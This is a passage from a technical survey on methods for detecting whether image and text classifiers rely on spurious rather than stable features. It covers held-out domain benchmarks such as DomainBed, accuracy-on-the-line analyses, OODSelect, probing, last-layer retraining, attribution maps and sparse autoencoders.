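A model used to label or edit a feature may also have learned that feature badly. If it makes the same mistakes as the model under test, the test becomes circular.

Suppose another model labels the backgrounds in the Waterbirds example. It mistakes ten of the 20 land backgrounds behind waterbirds for water, perhaps because of some blue sky. If these are the same ten photographs that the tested model got wrong, the group "waterbird on land" now contains only the ten that the tested model got right, and its accuracy is 100%. The other ten move to "waterbird on water", where accuracy falls only from 90% to 86%. The worst-group accuracy rises from 50% to 80%, the score for landbirds on water, although the tested model hasn't changed. If the labeller had mislabelled ten of the 20 at random, the expected accuracy for "waterbird on land" would have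 stayed at 50%. A labeller that shares the tested model's errors can therefore distort the results more than one that makes more errors at random.

SpuriVerse is vulnerable to this problem because GPT-4o made the original errors, proposed their causes, helped decide which cases to keep and was among the models tested. Human reviewers rejected 89% of the cases it proposed, so relying on GPT-4o alone would have produced a very different benchmark. But the reviewers could not add cases that GPT-4o had missed.

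In *LIBERTy*, Toker, Calderon and colleagues (2026) provide evidence that agreement with human edits can be misleading. They specify a causal model of features such as a job applicant's gender, education and experience, and use GPT-4o to turn each set of values into a text. To change a feature, they set its new value, update everything that depends on it and generate the text again. They use the resulting change in a classifier's output as the reference answer for methods that estimate the feature's effect.

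In earlier work, edits by language models gave the best estimates on CEBaB, where the reference answers come from human edits. On the new data, the average error of such edits was 0.55, compared with 0.34 for a method that finds a similar existing text with the desired feature. Toker and colleagues suggest that language models are good at imitating how people edit short reviews, which is not the same as reproducing how the text would have differed if the feature had been different. The reference answers in the new data are exact only for texts written by GPT-4o.

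Using several editors and judges can reveal some errors. When Ding and colleagues tested Gemini 2.5 Flash with two image editors, its score changed by at most 0.01, even though one editor was also a Gemini model. Replacing the language model that extracted the features and judged the responses changed the score more, by 0.06 to 0.08. Agreement between the editors is reassuring, but they could still share a mistake if they were trained on similar data.

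Controls with known answers do not depend on such agreement. In the typo test, two rewrites removed a bias that one rewrite did not. Ravuru and Srivastava tried their method on sentiment classifiers, where the candidate patterns were words that express the sentiment. Removing these words while preserving the sentiment changed the average probability by less than one point, so editing a text does not by itself produce a large effect. These controls use features that a program can insert or detect, and the procedure may make different errors on features that only a person or a learned model can recognize.

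This limitation matters most for stable features, because a program can confirm that a word is gone, but not that a sentence still has the same meaning or that an X-ray shows a plausible case of pneumonia. In *Spatially Gated Diffusion for Localized Counterfactual Chest Radiograph Editing* (2026), two readers judged edited X-rays for 240 requests without knowing which method had produced them. They checked whether each edit had achieved its goal and whether anything else had changed. According to the paper, even this does not establish "physiological counterfactual validity", meaning that the edited image shows how the patient's X-ray would have looked with the disease added or removed.

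## Accuracy on held-out domains

Most papers on domain generalization report accuracy on held-out domains instead of using any of the tests above. They train a model on all but one domain, test it on the one left out, and repeat this for each domain. *Structure-agnostic Causal Representation Learning* (2026), for example, proposes a method for learning causal features and compares it with ERM and IRM on this measure. The procedure needs only class labels and the domain of each example.

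Using held-out accuracy to detect stable features assumes that spurious features change between domains. If they do, a model that relies on them should fail in a new domain, and a model that does not fail must have learned something stable. But a spurious feature can keep its relation to the label in the held-out domain, as colour did when the test digits differed from the training digits only in angle, and a model can then rely on it without losing accuracy.

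### How far colour has to fall

Colored MNIST, which Arjovsky and colleagues built to test IRM, shows when the reasoning holds. It contains the coloured digits described earlier, without the rotation, so shape predicts the label correctly 75% of the time in every domain. Colour does so 90% of the time in one training domain and 80% in the other. If colour agrees with the label in a fraction a of the held-out images, a classifier that uses only colour has accuracy a.

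| Agreement of colour with the label in the held-out domain | Shape only | Colour only | Follows colour on a random half of the images, shape on the rest |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 75% | 90% | 82.5% |
| 80% | 75% | 80% | 77.5% |
| 75% | 75% | 75% | 75% |
| 60% | 75% | 60% | 67.5% |
| 10% | 75% | 10% | 42.5% |

The shape classifier scores higher than the colour classifier only when colour agrees with the label less than 75% of the time. At 80% agreement, a developer comparing the two would choose colour, much as ERM beat the oracle on the slab data under a mild shift. The test can work without reversing the relationship between colour and label. At 60% agreement, colour still predicts the right label more often than not, but less often than shape does.

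In general, a model that follows colour on a fraction w of the images and shape on the rest has accuracy

0.75 + (a − 0.75) × w.

Arjovsky and colleagues set a to 0.1 in their test domain, so a model with w = 0.2 scores 62%. A model that ignores colour but misreads some digits could also score 62%. A second held-out domain with a = 0.9 would distinguish them, because the first model's accuracy would rise to 78% while the second's would stay at 62%.

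Real data rarely offer such a second domain, so the cause of a low score is often unclear. *An Intervention-Based Framework for Shortcut Diagnosis in Spoofing Countermeasures* (2026) points out that a change in conditions lowers the accuracy of almost any model, including one that has learned the right features. A model that relies on a shortcut fails more selectively, mainly in cases where the accidental correlation no longer holds.

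The training domains also affect held-out accuracy. The usual version of Colored MNIST has three domains, in which color agrees with the label 90%, 80% and 10% of the time, and researchers hold out each in turn. When they hold out either of the first two, the training data includes the third, and color agrees with the label only 45% or 50% of the time on average. A model trained ideally on the pooled data then follows shape. Ideal training would score 75% on each of the first two domains and 10% on the third, for an average of 53%. However, only the third test has training data in which color predicts the label better than shape does.

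*Target Conditioned Representation Independence (TCRI); From Domain-Invariant to Domain-General Representations* (2022) added a fourth domain. When that domain's agreement was 70%, accuracy on the reversed domain remained far below accuracy on the others. When its agreement was 20%, the gap was much smaller. This is because, with the reversed domain held out, the average agreement in training is above the 75% for shape in the first case (80%) and below it in the second (63%).

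### DomainBed

By 2020, researchers had proposed dozens of methods but tested them on different data, with different networks and different ways of choosing settings. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz (2020), in *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization*, compared nine methods under the same conditions. Their software, DomainBed, includes seven image data sets: Colored MNIST, Rotated MNIST, PACS, DomainNet, VLCS (photographs from four older collections), Office-Home (household and office objects in four styles) and Terra Incognita (animals photographed by automatic cameras at four locations). They tried 20 random settings for each combination of method and held-out domain and repeated the study three times, training 45,900 networks.

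Carefully tuned ERM matched or beat the specialized methods. It also beat the best published averages on four of the data sets.

| Data set | Best published result | ERM in DomainBed |
|---|---|---|
| Rotated MNIST | 97.2% | 98.0% |
| PACS | 84.5% | 85.7% |
| VLCS | 75.9% | 77.4% |
| Office-Home | 65.5% | 67.5% |

Part of this lead probably came from using a larger network. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz used ResNet-50 for photographs, while most earlier work on PACS and VLCS used ResNet-18. The comparison within DomainBed is fairer because all the methods share a network. *Robust Domain Generalization under Divergent Marginal and Conditional Distributions* (2026) reprints later DomainBed results for PACS, in which ERM scores 85.5%, IRM 83.5% and CORAL 86.2%.

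Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz also argued that a method is incomplete without a rule for choosing its settings, and they compared three rules. The first picks the model with the best accuracy on unused images from the training domains. On Colored MNIST, a model that uses colour scores 85% on these images and one that uses shape scores 75%, so this rule selects colour. The second rule trains on all but one of the training domains and tests on the remaining one. Colour scores 80% and 90% on the two original training domains, so it again averages 85%, against 75% for shape. The third rule uses labelled images from the test domain and does select shape, but they call it an oracle and do not accept it as a valid way to compare methods. Without data from the new domain, a developer who chose by accuracy on Colored MNIST would therefore pick the wrong model.

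In later studies, specialized methods have at best a modest lead over ERM. On PACS, *Learning Subset-Shared Invariances for Domain Generalization with Mixture-of-Experts* reports 83.8% for ERM, 81.1% for IRM and 87.3% for the best method it compares. With a frozen pretrained network, *Structure-agnostic Causal Representation Learning* reports 62.2% for both ERM and IRM, and about two points more for its own method. These gains are small compared with the changes that can come from rerunning an experiment. On Terra Incognita, the published figures are 47.6% for CORAL and 46.1% for ERM, but *Common Principal Component Networks for Domain Generalization* (2026) reproduced both and got 41.6% for CORAL and 49.0% for ERM. According to *Are We Making Progress in Multimodal Domain Generalization?* (2026), DomainBed showed that most of the earlier gains came from inconsistent evaluation.

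### Two explanations for the tie

Methods designed to find stable features may gain little over ERM either because spurious features do little harm in natural images or because relying on them does not reduce accuracy on the held-out domains.

Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz noted a difference between the data sets that supports the second explanation. In Colored MNIST the domain affects how images relate to labels, whereas in the other six it changes the images but probably carries no information about their labels. *OoD Bench* (2022) calls the first kind of change correlation shift and the second diversity shift. A sketch of a dog has no fur texture, so a model that relies on texture loses a clue. But the sketch doesn't have a horse's texture either, so it doesn't push the model towards a particular wrong answer, as a reversed colour does.

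The main evidence for the first explanation is a pattern called accuracy on the line, which *Agreement-on-the-Line* (Baek, Jiang and colleagues) credits to Miller and colleagues (2021). On many benchmarks, models that are more accurate on the training domains are also more accurate on the held-out domain. When each model is plotted by its two accuracies, the points lie close to a straight line after both accuracies are put through the probit transform, which turns 50% into 0, 84% into 1 and 98% into 2. If spurious features were important, we would expect the models that exploit them most to do best on the training domains and worst on the held-out domain.

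### What a straight line can mean

*Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?* (Salaudeen, Chiou et al., 2025) derives necessary and sufficient conditions for a shift to reveal whether a model relies on spurious features, and shows that accuracy on the line disappears when those conditions hold. A benchmark that shows accuracy on the line is therefore misspecified as a test of such reliance. An earlier workshop paper, *On Domain Generalization Datasets as Proxy Benchmarks for Causal Representation Learning*, gives one sufficient condition, that the spurious correlation reverses in the held-out domain or becomes weak enough relative to the noise.

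The coloured digits show the connection. Suppose a group of models differ only in w, the fraction of images on which they follow colour. Then

training accuracy = 0.75 + 0.10 × w

held-out accuracy = 0.75 + (a − 0.75) × w.

If a is above 0.75, both accuracies rise with w, so the models form a rising line. The line falls if a is below 0.75, which is also the threshold at which the shape classifier becomes the more accurate one.

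Real models also differ in how well they read shape, which can produce a rising line even when colour has reversed. Suppose every model follows colour on 20% of the images, and a model's accuracy on the rest is r. Its training accuracy is then 0.8r + 0.17, and its accuracy at a = 0.1 is 0.8r + 0.02. The models fall on a perfect rising line, though each loses 15 points in the new domain. A rising line can therefore also mean that the models all rely on the spurious feature to the same extent. In that case the benchmark is a good one, because a model that had stopped relying on colour would be well above the line.

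When reliance and skill both vary, the points may not form a line. *Accuracy on the Curve* (2023) found a moon-shaped pattern in data with spurious correlations. Spurious correlations also affect a method from Baek and colleagues, which uses how often pairs of models agree to estimate held-out accuracy without labels. When they were present, agreement was higher than accuracy, as one would expect if the models share a shortcut and make the same mistakes.

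Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues audited widely used data sets and found that in most of them, models with higher accuracy on the training domains also have higher accuracy on the held-out domain. Colored MNIST with the reversed domain held out meets their condition for a suitable data set by construction. The few suitable natural data sets tend to involve what they call natural interventions, in which an outside event, such as a pandemic, changes the data. Stanford HAI's *Better Benchmarks for Safety-Critical AI Applications* (2025) reports that the team also found spurious correlations a concern in Civil Comments, a collection of online comments.

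The paper illustrates the danger with a model for detecting collapsed lungs that had learned to look for the chest tube doctors insert after the diagnosis. Testing the model at a second hospital would not reveal this flaw if the collapsed-lung images there also showed tubes, however different the scanners were. The paper recommends choosing benchmarks without "accuracy on the line" (a strong correlation between accuracy on the training domain and accuracy on held-out domains). It also recommends not averaging results over data sets, since an average can hide the few that matter.

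A benchmark that displays the line may still be useful to someone deploying a model. If colour agrees with the label 80% of the time wherever the model will run, the colour classifier is the more accurate one. The benchmark then predicts performance correctly but gives no information about whether the model has learned shape.

### Searching for the images on which better models do worse

Even a rising line can hide a group of images for which the relation is reversed. Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, developed a method called OODSelect to look for such groups:

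1. Train many different models on the training domains. They trained between 710 and 4,200 per data set, varying the architecture, pretraining and settings.
2. Record each model's accuracy on unused examples from the training domains, and which held-out examples it classifies correctly.
3. Choose a subset size, and search for the held-out examples on which the two accuracies have the lowest correlation across models. The search gives every example a weight between 0 and 1 and adjusts the weights by gradient descent.
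4. Compute the correlation on this subset again, using models that played no part in the search.

They count a correlation as a reversal if it is −0.3 or lower. The table shows the largest subsets they report with a reversal. For each one, it also gives the correlations for random subsets of the same size and for the same number of the most often misclassified examples.

| Held-out data | Size of subset | Share of test set | Correlation | Random subset | Hardest examples |
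|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays from a fifth source | 55,000 | 77% | −0.46 | 0.84 | 0.84 |
| Civil Comments | 25,000 | 47% | −0.96 | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| Tissue slides, hospital 5 | 60,000 | 41% | −0.62 | 0.80 | 0.54 |
| VLCS, LabelMe photographs | 800 | 30% | −0.33 | 0.94 | −0.23 |
| Tissue slides, hospital 4 | 35,000 | 27% | −0.54 | 0.99 | 0.92 |
| Terra Incognita, location L46 | 1,500 | 25% | −0.40 | 0.90 | −0.22 |

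The subset makes up more than half of the test set only for the chest X-rays. For the sketches in PACS, the largest subset has about 250 images, or 6% of the test set, and the researchers warn that a subset this small may not be informative.

They also report that their conclusions hold for rank correlation, which a few unusual models cannot distort. The conclusions do hold for the X-rays, but not for hospital 5, where the rank correlation on the same 60,000 slides is +0.28.

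### Can the selection itself create the pattern?

With thousands of examples to choose from, a search can nearly always find a subset on which a fixed group of models shows a falling line, if only by fitting their random errors. The fourth step guards against this by testing the subset on new models, which would not repeat those errors. The new models still resemble the old ones, because the researchers split a single pool at random. When they instead put different architecture families in the two groups, the correlation on the X-rays weakened but remained negative. Chance is therefore unlikely to explain the clearest results.

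The results from fresh models do not show that spurious features are the cause. The search selects any images on which better models do worse, and wrong labels can also make better models do worse. If a group of images in a two-class task is mislabeled, a model that correctly recognizes 80% of them scores 20%, and a better model that recognizes 90% scores only 10%. New models would repeat this pattern even if no model used a spurious feature. Differences in hospitals' standards for calling an X-ray abnormal could also produce it, because a model that had learned the training hospitals' standard more exactly would disagree more often with a new hospital's labels.

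Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues use the hardest examples as a control for label noise and general difficulty. The correlation for the 1,000 hardest X-rays is 0.00, probably because nearly every model gets them wrong, so accuracy barely varies. The control therefore leaves out mislabelled images whose wrong labels weaker models sometimes predict. On VLCS and Terra Incognita, the hardest examples also give correlations within the margin of error of those in the table. The selected subsets differ more from the hardest examples when they are smaller. For 1,000 selected images from Terra Incognita, the correlation is −0.77, compared with −0.24 for the hardest 1,000.

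Some VLCS images may be mislabelled. In *Is Large-Scale Pretraining the Secret to Good Domain Generalization?*, Teterwak, Saito and colleagues (2025) inspected samples from five DomainBed data sets and discarded 12.4% of VLCS because wrong labels were common among the images they removed.

Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues also tested vision-language models that they had not trained on these data, and the results are some evidence against wrong labels as the main cause. A better model of this kind should disagree with wrong labels more often, yet accuracy on the selected subsets rose with accuracy on the training domains. The correlation was at least 0.62 on each of the five data sets they list, and lowest on VLCS. But images that all the trained models classify correctly could also produce this correlation if the subsets contain many of them.

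Such images also make the size of a subset hard to interpret, because a correlation does not measure how much accuracy changes. Suppose every model is right on 900 of 1,000 images, and accuracy on the other 100 falls from 60% to 40% as training accuracy rises. Accuracy on the whole subset falls only from 96% to 94%, but the correlation can still be −1. Similarly, a much smaller group of X-rays could turn the correlation negative while accuracy on the rest stays the same, so the finding does not mean that a spurious feature misleads models on 77% of the X-rays.

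Finding what the selected images have in common would be the clearest way to identify the cause. Among the selected X-rays, 68% have the label "Pleural Other", compared with 61% of the full test set, and the two sets also differ in sex, race and the presence of support devices. These differences are statistically significant, but they do not show which feature the models used. For the natural images, the researchers used language and vision models to propose descriptions. One description proposed for VLCS, a dataset of everyday photographs, was "x-ray or radiographic". The researchers acknowledge that this approach gave inconsistent results.

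OODSelect shows that a correlation can be strongly positive over a whole test set but negative over a large part of it, which weakens the argument that spurious features are rare. To show that a spurious feature caused a particular reversal, researchers would still have to identify the feature and change it.

### Domains that pretraining has already covered

The vision-language models also make it less clear whether a held-out domain is new. Developers usually start with a network pretrained on a large collection of images, which may include sketches, paintings and product photographs like those in the benchmarks. *Domain Generalization in-the-Wild* (2025) finds that the domains within standard benchmarks are poorly separated, and suggests that this overlap may be one reason CLIP performs well on them.

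Teterwak and colleagues used an open version of CLIP pretrained on 400 million images and captions. Before any further training, they computed the cosine similarity between the model's representation of each test image and its representation of a phrase containing the correct label, such as "a photo of a dog". They called images with a similarity of at least 0.21 "in-pretraining" and the rest "out-of-pretraining". They also removed images with a similarity below 0.15, where many labels were wrong, or above 0.4, where the label was often written in the picture.

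They then trained models in the usual way and reported accuracy separately for the two groups, averaged over five data sets.

| Model | In-pretraining | Out-of-pretraining | Unsplit test sets |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP without further training | 79.0% | 48.1% | 71.5% |
| ERM | 71.1% | 47.0% | 65.5% |
| CORAL | 70.6% | 45.8% | 65.0% |
| MIRO + MPA (two older methods combined) | 84.1% | 57.2% | 77.7% |
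| CLIPood (a recent method) | 84.7% | 57.1% | 78.1% |
| Oracle, also trained on the test domain | 91.0% | 75.8% | 86.8% |

Training CLIP with ERM on the benchmark's domains lowered its accuracy, from 97.0% to 85.2% on PACS. A high score on held-out sketches can therefore come entirely from pretraining, rather than from a stable feature learned by training on photographs, paintings and cartoons. Pretraining alone is not enough on Terra Incognita, where CLIP scores 33.2% without further training, compared with 58.5% for CLIPood and 92.4% for the oracle.

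Teterwak and colleagues conclude that current methods mainly exploit pretrained features and do not learn new ones that generalize. The best methods come within seven points of the oracle on images that CLIP had already learned well, but only within about 19 on images it had not. They still beat ERM by ten points on that second group, so their advantage is not limited to images CLIP had learned well.

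The group names imply more than the score measures. A low score means CLIP did not connect the image with its label, whatever the pretraining data contained. Similarity to the nearest pretraining image predicted final accuracy much less well than the score did. On most data sets, low-scoring images also tended to show smaller objects, and even the oracle was 15 points less accurate on these images. The split therefore partly separates easy images from hard ones.

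*Rethinking the Evaluation Protocol of Domain Generalization* (2024) proposes reducing the overlap by using several test domains and either training from scratch or pretraining without labels. Pretraining without labels would prevent a model from learning that a particular sketch shows a dog, but the model could still have seen thousands of sketches.

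## Looking for the features inside the model

Held-out accuracy can reveal a spurious feature only if the feature's relation to the label changes in the held-out domain. But anyone with access to a model can compute its representation Φ(x) for any input, even without data from such a domain. A developer might therefore hope to find the features in Φ(x) without knowing how hospitals or cameras differ.

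### Training a probe

Probing for a feature takes three steps:

1. Freeze the trained model and compute Φ(x) for examples with a recorded value of the feature.
2. Train a small classifier, usually a linear one, to predict that value from Φ(x).
3. Measure the classifier's accuracy on other examples.

A probe can be accurate even if the model has learned nothing. Hermann and Lampinen (2020), in *What shapes feature representations?*, gave networks images of a large letter made up of small copies of another letter. A linear probe on the last convolutional layer of an untrained network identified either letter more than 60% of the time, when guessing would succeed about 4% of the time. The probe can do this because a network with random weights still passes on much of its input. To find out what training added, a researcher has to run the same probe on an untrained copy. When Hermann and Lampinen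 trained networks to name one of the two letters, the probe became more accurate on that letter and less accurate on the other, though still better than chance.

The first step requires recorded values of the feature, and nobody has recorded them for most stable features, such as the shape of a digit. Attribute inference on the coloured digits had the same requirement. Most data sets used for domain generalization do record the domain, so researchers often probe for the domain instead.

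### Probing for the domain

In *OOD-Probe*, Zhu, Shahtalebi and Rudzicz (2022) trained networks with 22 methods from DomainBed and attached linear probes at several depths to predict which training domain an image came from. The probes beat chance on all four data sets, though only slightly on Colored MNIST, so the methods had not removed all information about the domain. The probes were most accurate in the early layers on Rotated MNIST, where the domain is the rotation angle, and in the middle layers on PACS and VLCS. A layer cannot contain more information about the domain than the layer that feeds it, so the middle layers must represent this information in a form that is easier for a linear probe to use.

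The probe's low accuracy on Colored MNIST does not show that the models ignored colour. If the two labels are equally common, half the digits in every domain are red, so the probe can't predict the domain from colour alone. It needs both colour and shape, which indicate the same label in 70% of images in the training domain where colour matches the label 90% of the time, and in 65% of images in the one where it matches 80% of the time. The best possible guess based on this difference is right 52.5% of the time. If a representation held only colour or only shape, the probe's accuracy would be 50%.

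A representation that reveals the domain may also generalize well. On Rotated MNIST, Zhu and colleagues found that CDANN and CORAL had almost the same held-out accuracy (97% and 98%), but a probe on the last hidden layer identified the domain 55% of the time for CDANN and 26% for CORAL. Models with higher probe accuracy generally had higher held-out accuracy on three of the data sets, but lower held-out accuracy on VLCS.

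Galstyan, Harutyunyan and colleagues (2021), in *Failure Modes of Domain Generalization Algorithms*, found a case in which hiding the domain coincided with worse features. They trained models to detect tumours in tissue slides from several hospitals. As training continued, it became harder to identify a slide's hospital from its representation, but the representations of slides from new hospitals often became less useful for finding tumours. The researchers then froze a pretrained network whose representations clearly distinguished the hospitals, and trained only a final layer. The error at the test hospital was 7.7%, compared with 28.7% for ordinary training. The two networks also differed in architecture and pretraining, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of hiding the domain. Galstyan and colleagues leave open whether hiding the domain made the features worse.

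### Probes that read a different feature

A probe trained on the right labels can still rely on the wrong feature. Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022), in *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection*, prove that this can happen even when the intended feature has its own part of the representation and would give the probe 100% accuracy by itself. It happens because standard training tends towards the boundary with the widest margin, which is the distance from the boundary to the nearest example.

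Suppose a representation consists of one number c for colour and one number s for shape. A probe must distinguish red digits, which have a positive c, from green ones, which have a negative c.

| Digit | c | s | c + s | s after removal of the probe's direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (red) | 1 | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| B (green) | −1 | −1 | −2 | 0 |
| C (red) | 3 | −1 | 2 | −2 |
| D (green) | −3 | 1 | −2 | 2 |

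A probe that uses only c classifies all four digits correctly with a margin of 1, and a probe that uses c + s does so with a margin of about 1.41. Training therefore favours the probe that includes shape. Its margin is larger because shape agrees with colour on A and B, the digits whose colour is hardest to read.

This is a problem for amnesic probing, the method of Elazar and colleagues that removes a feature from the representation to see whether the model's predictions get worse. Removing the direction c + s replaces s with (s − c)/2. A classifier that had used only shape would then give a score of zero for A and B and could only guess. Someone who saw its accuracy fall would wrongly conclude that it had used colour.

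Kumar and colleagues found the same failure on real text. They trained classifiers on examples that all had the same value of the spurious feature, so the classifiers could not learn it. They then repeatedly removed the directions that probes for that feature had found. In one task, the classifier decided whether one sentence contradicted another, and the spurious feature was whether negation words such as "never" were present. Accuracy fell to chance whenever negation and contradiction were correlated in the probe's data.

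Stopping the removal early can make a classifier rely more on the spurious feature. In a synthetic task, the spurious feature was sentence length, which agreed with the label in 80% of examples. When Kumar and colleagues stopped at the first drop in accuracy, changing the length moved the classifier's predicted probability by about 25 percentage points, more than before the removal. They recommend first testing any removal method on a classifier that does not use the feature, since a sound method should not make the classifier start using it.

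### Stable features that the final layer underuses

Training a probe on data in which the features are unrelated avoids this problem. Kirichenko and colleagues do this with last-layer retraining. They freeze the rest of the model and train a new final layer on a small set with equal numbers of examples from every group, such as waterbirds on land and waterbirds on water. Any large improvement must come from information that the representation already contained.

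| Data set | Spurious feature | Worst-group accuracy before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | Background | 74.9% | 92.9% |
| CelebA (hair colour in photographs) | Gender | 46.9% | 88.3% |
| MultiNLI (relation between two sentences) | Negation words | 65.9% | 74.7% |
| CivilComments (toxic comments) | Mentions of identity groups | 55.6% | 70.1% |

Kirichenko and colleagues also tested networks on birds against a plain grey background. A network trained only on birds with matching backgrounds scored 38.4% on the worst group of ordinary test images, but 94% on the grey ones. A network trained on grey backgrounds scored 95.5% on the grey images, so the first network had encoded the birds almost as well.

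These networks had been pretrained on ImageNet, which may have supplied the bird features. Kirichenko and colleagues therefore repeated the experiment without pretraining, on images with a handwritten zero or one above a harder picture. When the digit always matched the class of the lower picture in training, the networks relied on the digit and scored 0% on the worst group. A new final layer could still classify the lower picture accurately when it was another digit or a piece of clothing. When it was a car or a truck, the new layer did well only if at least 1% of the training images had broken the correlation. Shah and colleagues had found that networks ignore the harder half of such images, but these results show that a network can still encode features it doesn't use in its predictions.

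The final layer explains only part of the preference for texture. Retraining the last layer of a ResNet-50 on stylized photographs raised its shape bias from 21.4% to 34.0%. Training the whole network on them produced a shape bias of 81%.

In *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?*, Le, Schlötterer and Seifert (2023) applied the method to photographs of skin lesions. Nearly half of the benign lesions had a coloured patch stuck to the skin nearby, but none of the malignant ones did. To fill the missing group, the researchers pasted patches into some of the malignant images.

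| Group | Accuracy before retraining | After |
|---|---|---|
| Benign, no patch | 94.3% | 77.7% |
| Benign, with patch | 100.0% | 95.8% |
| Malignant, no patch | 64.4% | 85.8% |
| Malignant, with pasted patch | 65.0% | 98.6% |

Retraining greatly improved accuracy on the worst group, but it did not stop patches from affecting the model's predictions. Before retraining, a pasted patch made almost no difference to accuracy on malignant lesions. Afterwards, accuracy on those lesions was 13 points higher with a patch than without one. The new layer may have learned to distinguish pasted patches from real ones, since all the pasted patches in its training data were on malignant images.

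Le and colleagues also looked at which parts of an image activated individual neurons. Some neurons responded only to lesions, and some only to patches or other irrelevant areas. Others responded to the lesion when there was no patch but to the patch when there was one, and retraining kept some of these. A new final layer can change the weight of such a neuron but cannot separate its two roles. The researchers caution that their activation maps may be inaccurate.

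Last-layer retraining needs a label for the spurious feature in every example of the balanced set. It can therefore show that a model encodes birds separately from backgrounds only after someone has identified the background as a possible spurious feature.

### Maps of the pixels that affect the output

An attribution map needs no feature labels. It gives every pixel a score for its influence on the output, often based on how much the output would change if the pixel changed slightly. If a model detects arthritis from a hospital tag, the tag's pixels should get high scores, and a developer who had never thought about tags might notice them on the map.

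Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, tested this idea on models with known faults. They used X-rays of hands and knees and photographs of dogs, and added a tag, a striped pattern or a blurred background to all the training images of one class. They then added the same signal to test images that a model had assigned to other classes. If more than 85% of these images moved to the class trained with the signal, they called the model spurious. If fewer than 10% moved for every signal, they called it normal.

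Each map's score is its measured visual similarity to an ideal map that highlighted only the signal. A score above 0.75 means high similarity, and two unrelated images score close to zero. The table gives the results for tagged images and two kinds of map. The gradient map uses the raw effect of small pixel changes, while guided backpropagation keeps only positive influences as it traces the output back through the network.

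| Task | Gradient, spurious model | Gradient, normal model | Guided backpropagation, spurious model | Guided backpropagation, normal model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Age from hand X-rays | 0.65 | 0.56 | 0.81 | 0.61 |
| Arthritis from knee X-rays | 0.51 | 0.42 | 0.76 | 0.63 |
| Dog breeds | 0.71 | 0.76 | 0.88 | 0.81 |

The maps highlighted the tag whether or not the model relied on it, so a developer who saw the tag highlighted could not safely conclude that the model used it. For dog breeds, the normal model's gradient map was even closer to the ideal map for a faulty model. The maps did not reliably reveal reliance on the blurred background.

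A developer who does not suspect tags may also have no tagged images to inspect, so Adebayo and colleagues compared the two models' maps on untagged images. The gradient maps of hand X-rays did differ, with a similarity of only 0.37. But someone auditing a single model has no normal model to compare it with, and would not know which differences come from a fault and which from ordinary variation between networks.

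They then asked 200 people how strongly they would recommend using a dog-breed model, from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). About half had trained a machine learning model. Some participants received a warning about possible spurious signals. The table gives the median answers.

| Explanation shown | Normal model, no warning | Normal model, warning | Spurious model, no warning | Spurious model, warning |
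|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| Attribution map | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| Importance of named concepts | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Most influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Without a warning, the explanations at most moved people from approval to neutrality. Only people who had both a warning and scores for named concepts rejected the spurious model. To compute such a score, someone must supply example images of the concept, so this method also depends on someone already suspecting that concept.

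*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS): Some Post-Hoc Explanations May be Effective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlations* (2022) is more favourable to post-hoc explanations, as its title indicates. It proposes a score for comparing kinds of explanation when the user does not know the spurious signal. The score can help researchers choose a method, but an auditor still has to interpret the explanation of a particular model.

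Some methods automate that interpretation with a rule. *Token-Based Detection of Spurious Correlations in Vision Transformers* (2025) describes a test that removes one small piece of an image at a time to find the pieces that matter most, then counts those outside a box drawn around the object as spurious. Across ImageNet, networks with the same architecture but different training relied on such pieces to substantially different degrees. The rule can find unsuspected objects in the background, but it requires knowing where the main object is instead of what the features are. It would miss a shortcut inside the box, such as a texture that changes between domains.

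### Dictionaries and neurons

A sparse autoencoder proposes features without using labels or locations. It is a small network that learns to rewrite each representation as a combination of a few directions from a large dictionary:

Φ(x) ≈ f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + f_nd_n.

Here each d_j is a direction, and f_j is how strongly it appears in the input x. Training minimizes the squared error of this approximation plus a penalty that keeps most of these strengths at zero. A person then looks at the inputs with the highest f_j and tries to name what they have in common.

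Recent tests mostly ask whether such features can remove a spurious cue that the researchers already know. *Ensembling Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) uses short biographies in which a classifier must predict a person's profession, while gender is the spurious cue:

1. Train a classifier on biographies in which gender and profession are correlated.
2. Train a probe to predict gender, and find the dictionary features that contribute most to its predictions.
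3. Set those features to zero and train the profession classifier again.
4. Measure its accuracy on biographies in which the correlation is absent.

A large improvement means that the dictionary represents gender in separate features, so removing them does little harm to information about profession. On this benchmark, *Aligned Training* (2026) reports that its new method for training autoencoders beat the standard one on the small language model Pythia 160M, regardless of the number of active features. But the second step uses gender labels to choose among the dictionary's roughly 65,000 entries, so the result does not show that anyone would have noticed the gender features by reading the dictionary.

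*Steering CLIP's vision transformer with sparse autoencoders* (2025) also uses labels to select features. It splits the training images by whether the spurious cue is present, then removes every feature whose average strength is higher with the cue than without it by more than a threshold. This rule can also remove stable features. In the Waterbirds training data, about 85% of the images with water show a waterbird, compared with under 2% of those with land. The average strength of a perfect waterbird detector, which is 1 for waterbirds and 0 for landbirds, would therefore differ by about 0.84 between the two sets. A perfect water detector would differ by 1, so a threshold of 0.5 would remove both.

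*ShortcutProbe* (2025) comes closer to discovery. It learns a few vectors that represent a model's shortcuts, then displays the images most similar to each. On Waterbirds, one vector matched land backgrounds and the other matched water. This is encouraging, but the shortcut was easy to recognize because researchers who work with Waterbirds already know it is the background.

Researchers could skip the dictionary if single neurons were already understandable. Some neurons in the skin-lesion model seemed to be, but others responded sometimes to the lesion and sometimes to the patch.

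Understandable neurons would shorten the search for candidate features, but a person would still have to name the feature each neuron detects. If the images that most activate a neuron all show ducks on ponds, the neuron might detect ducks, ponds or both, and the person would need an image of a duck on land or an empty pond to find out which. Even a correct name wouldn't show whether the feature is stable, as was the case with texture.

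### Simple features take up more of the representation

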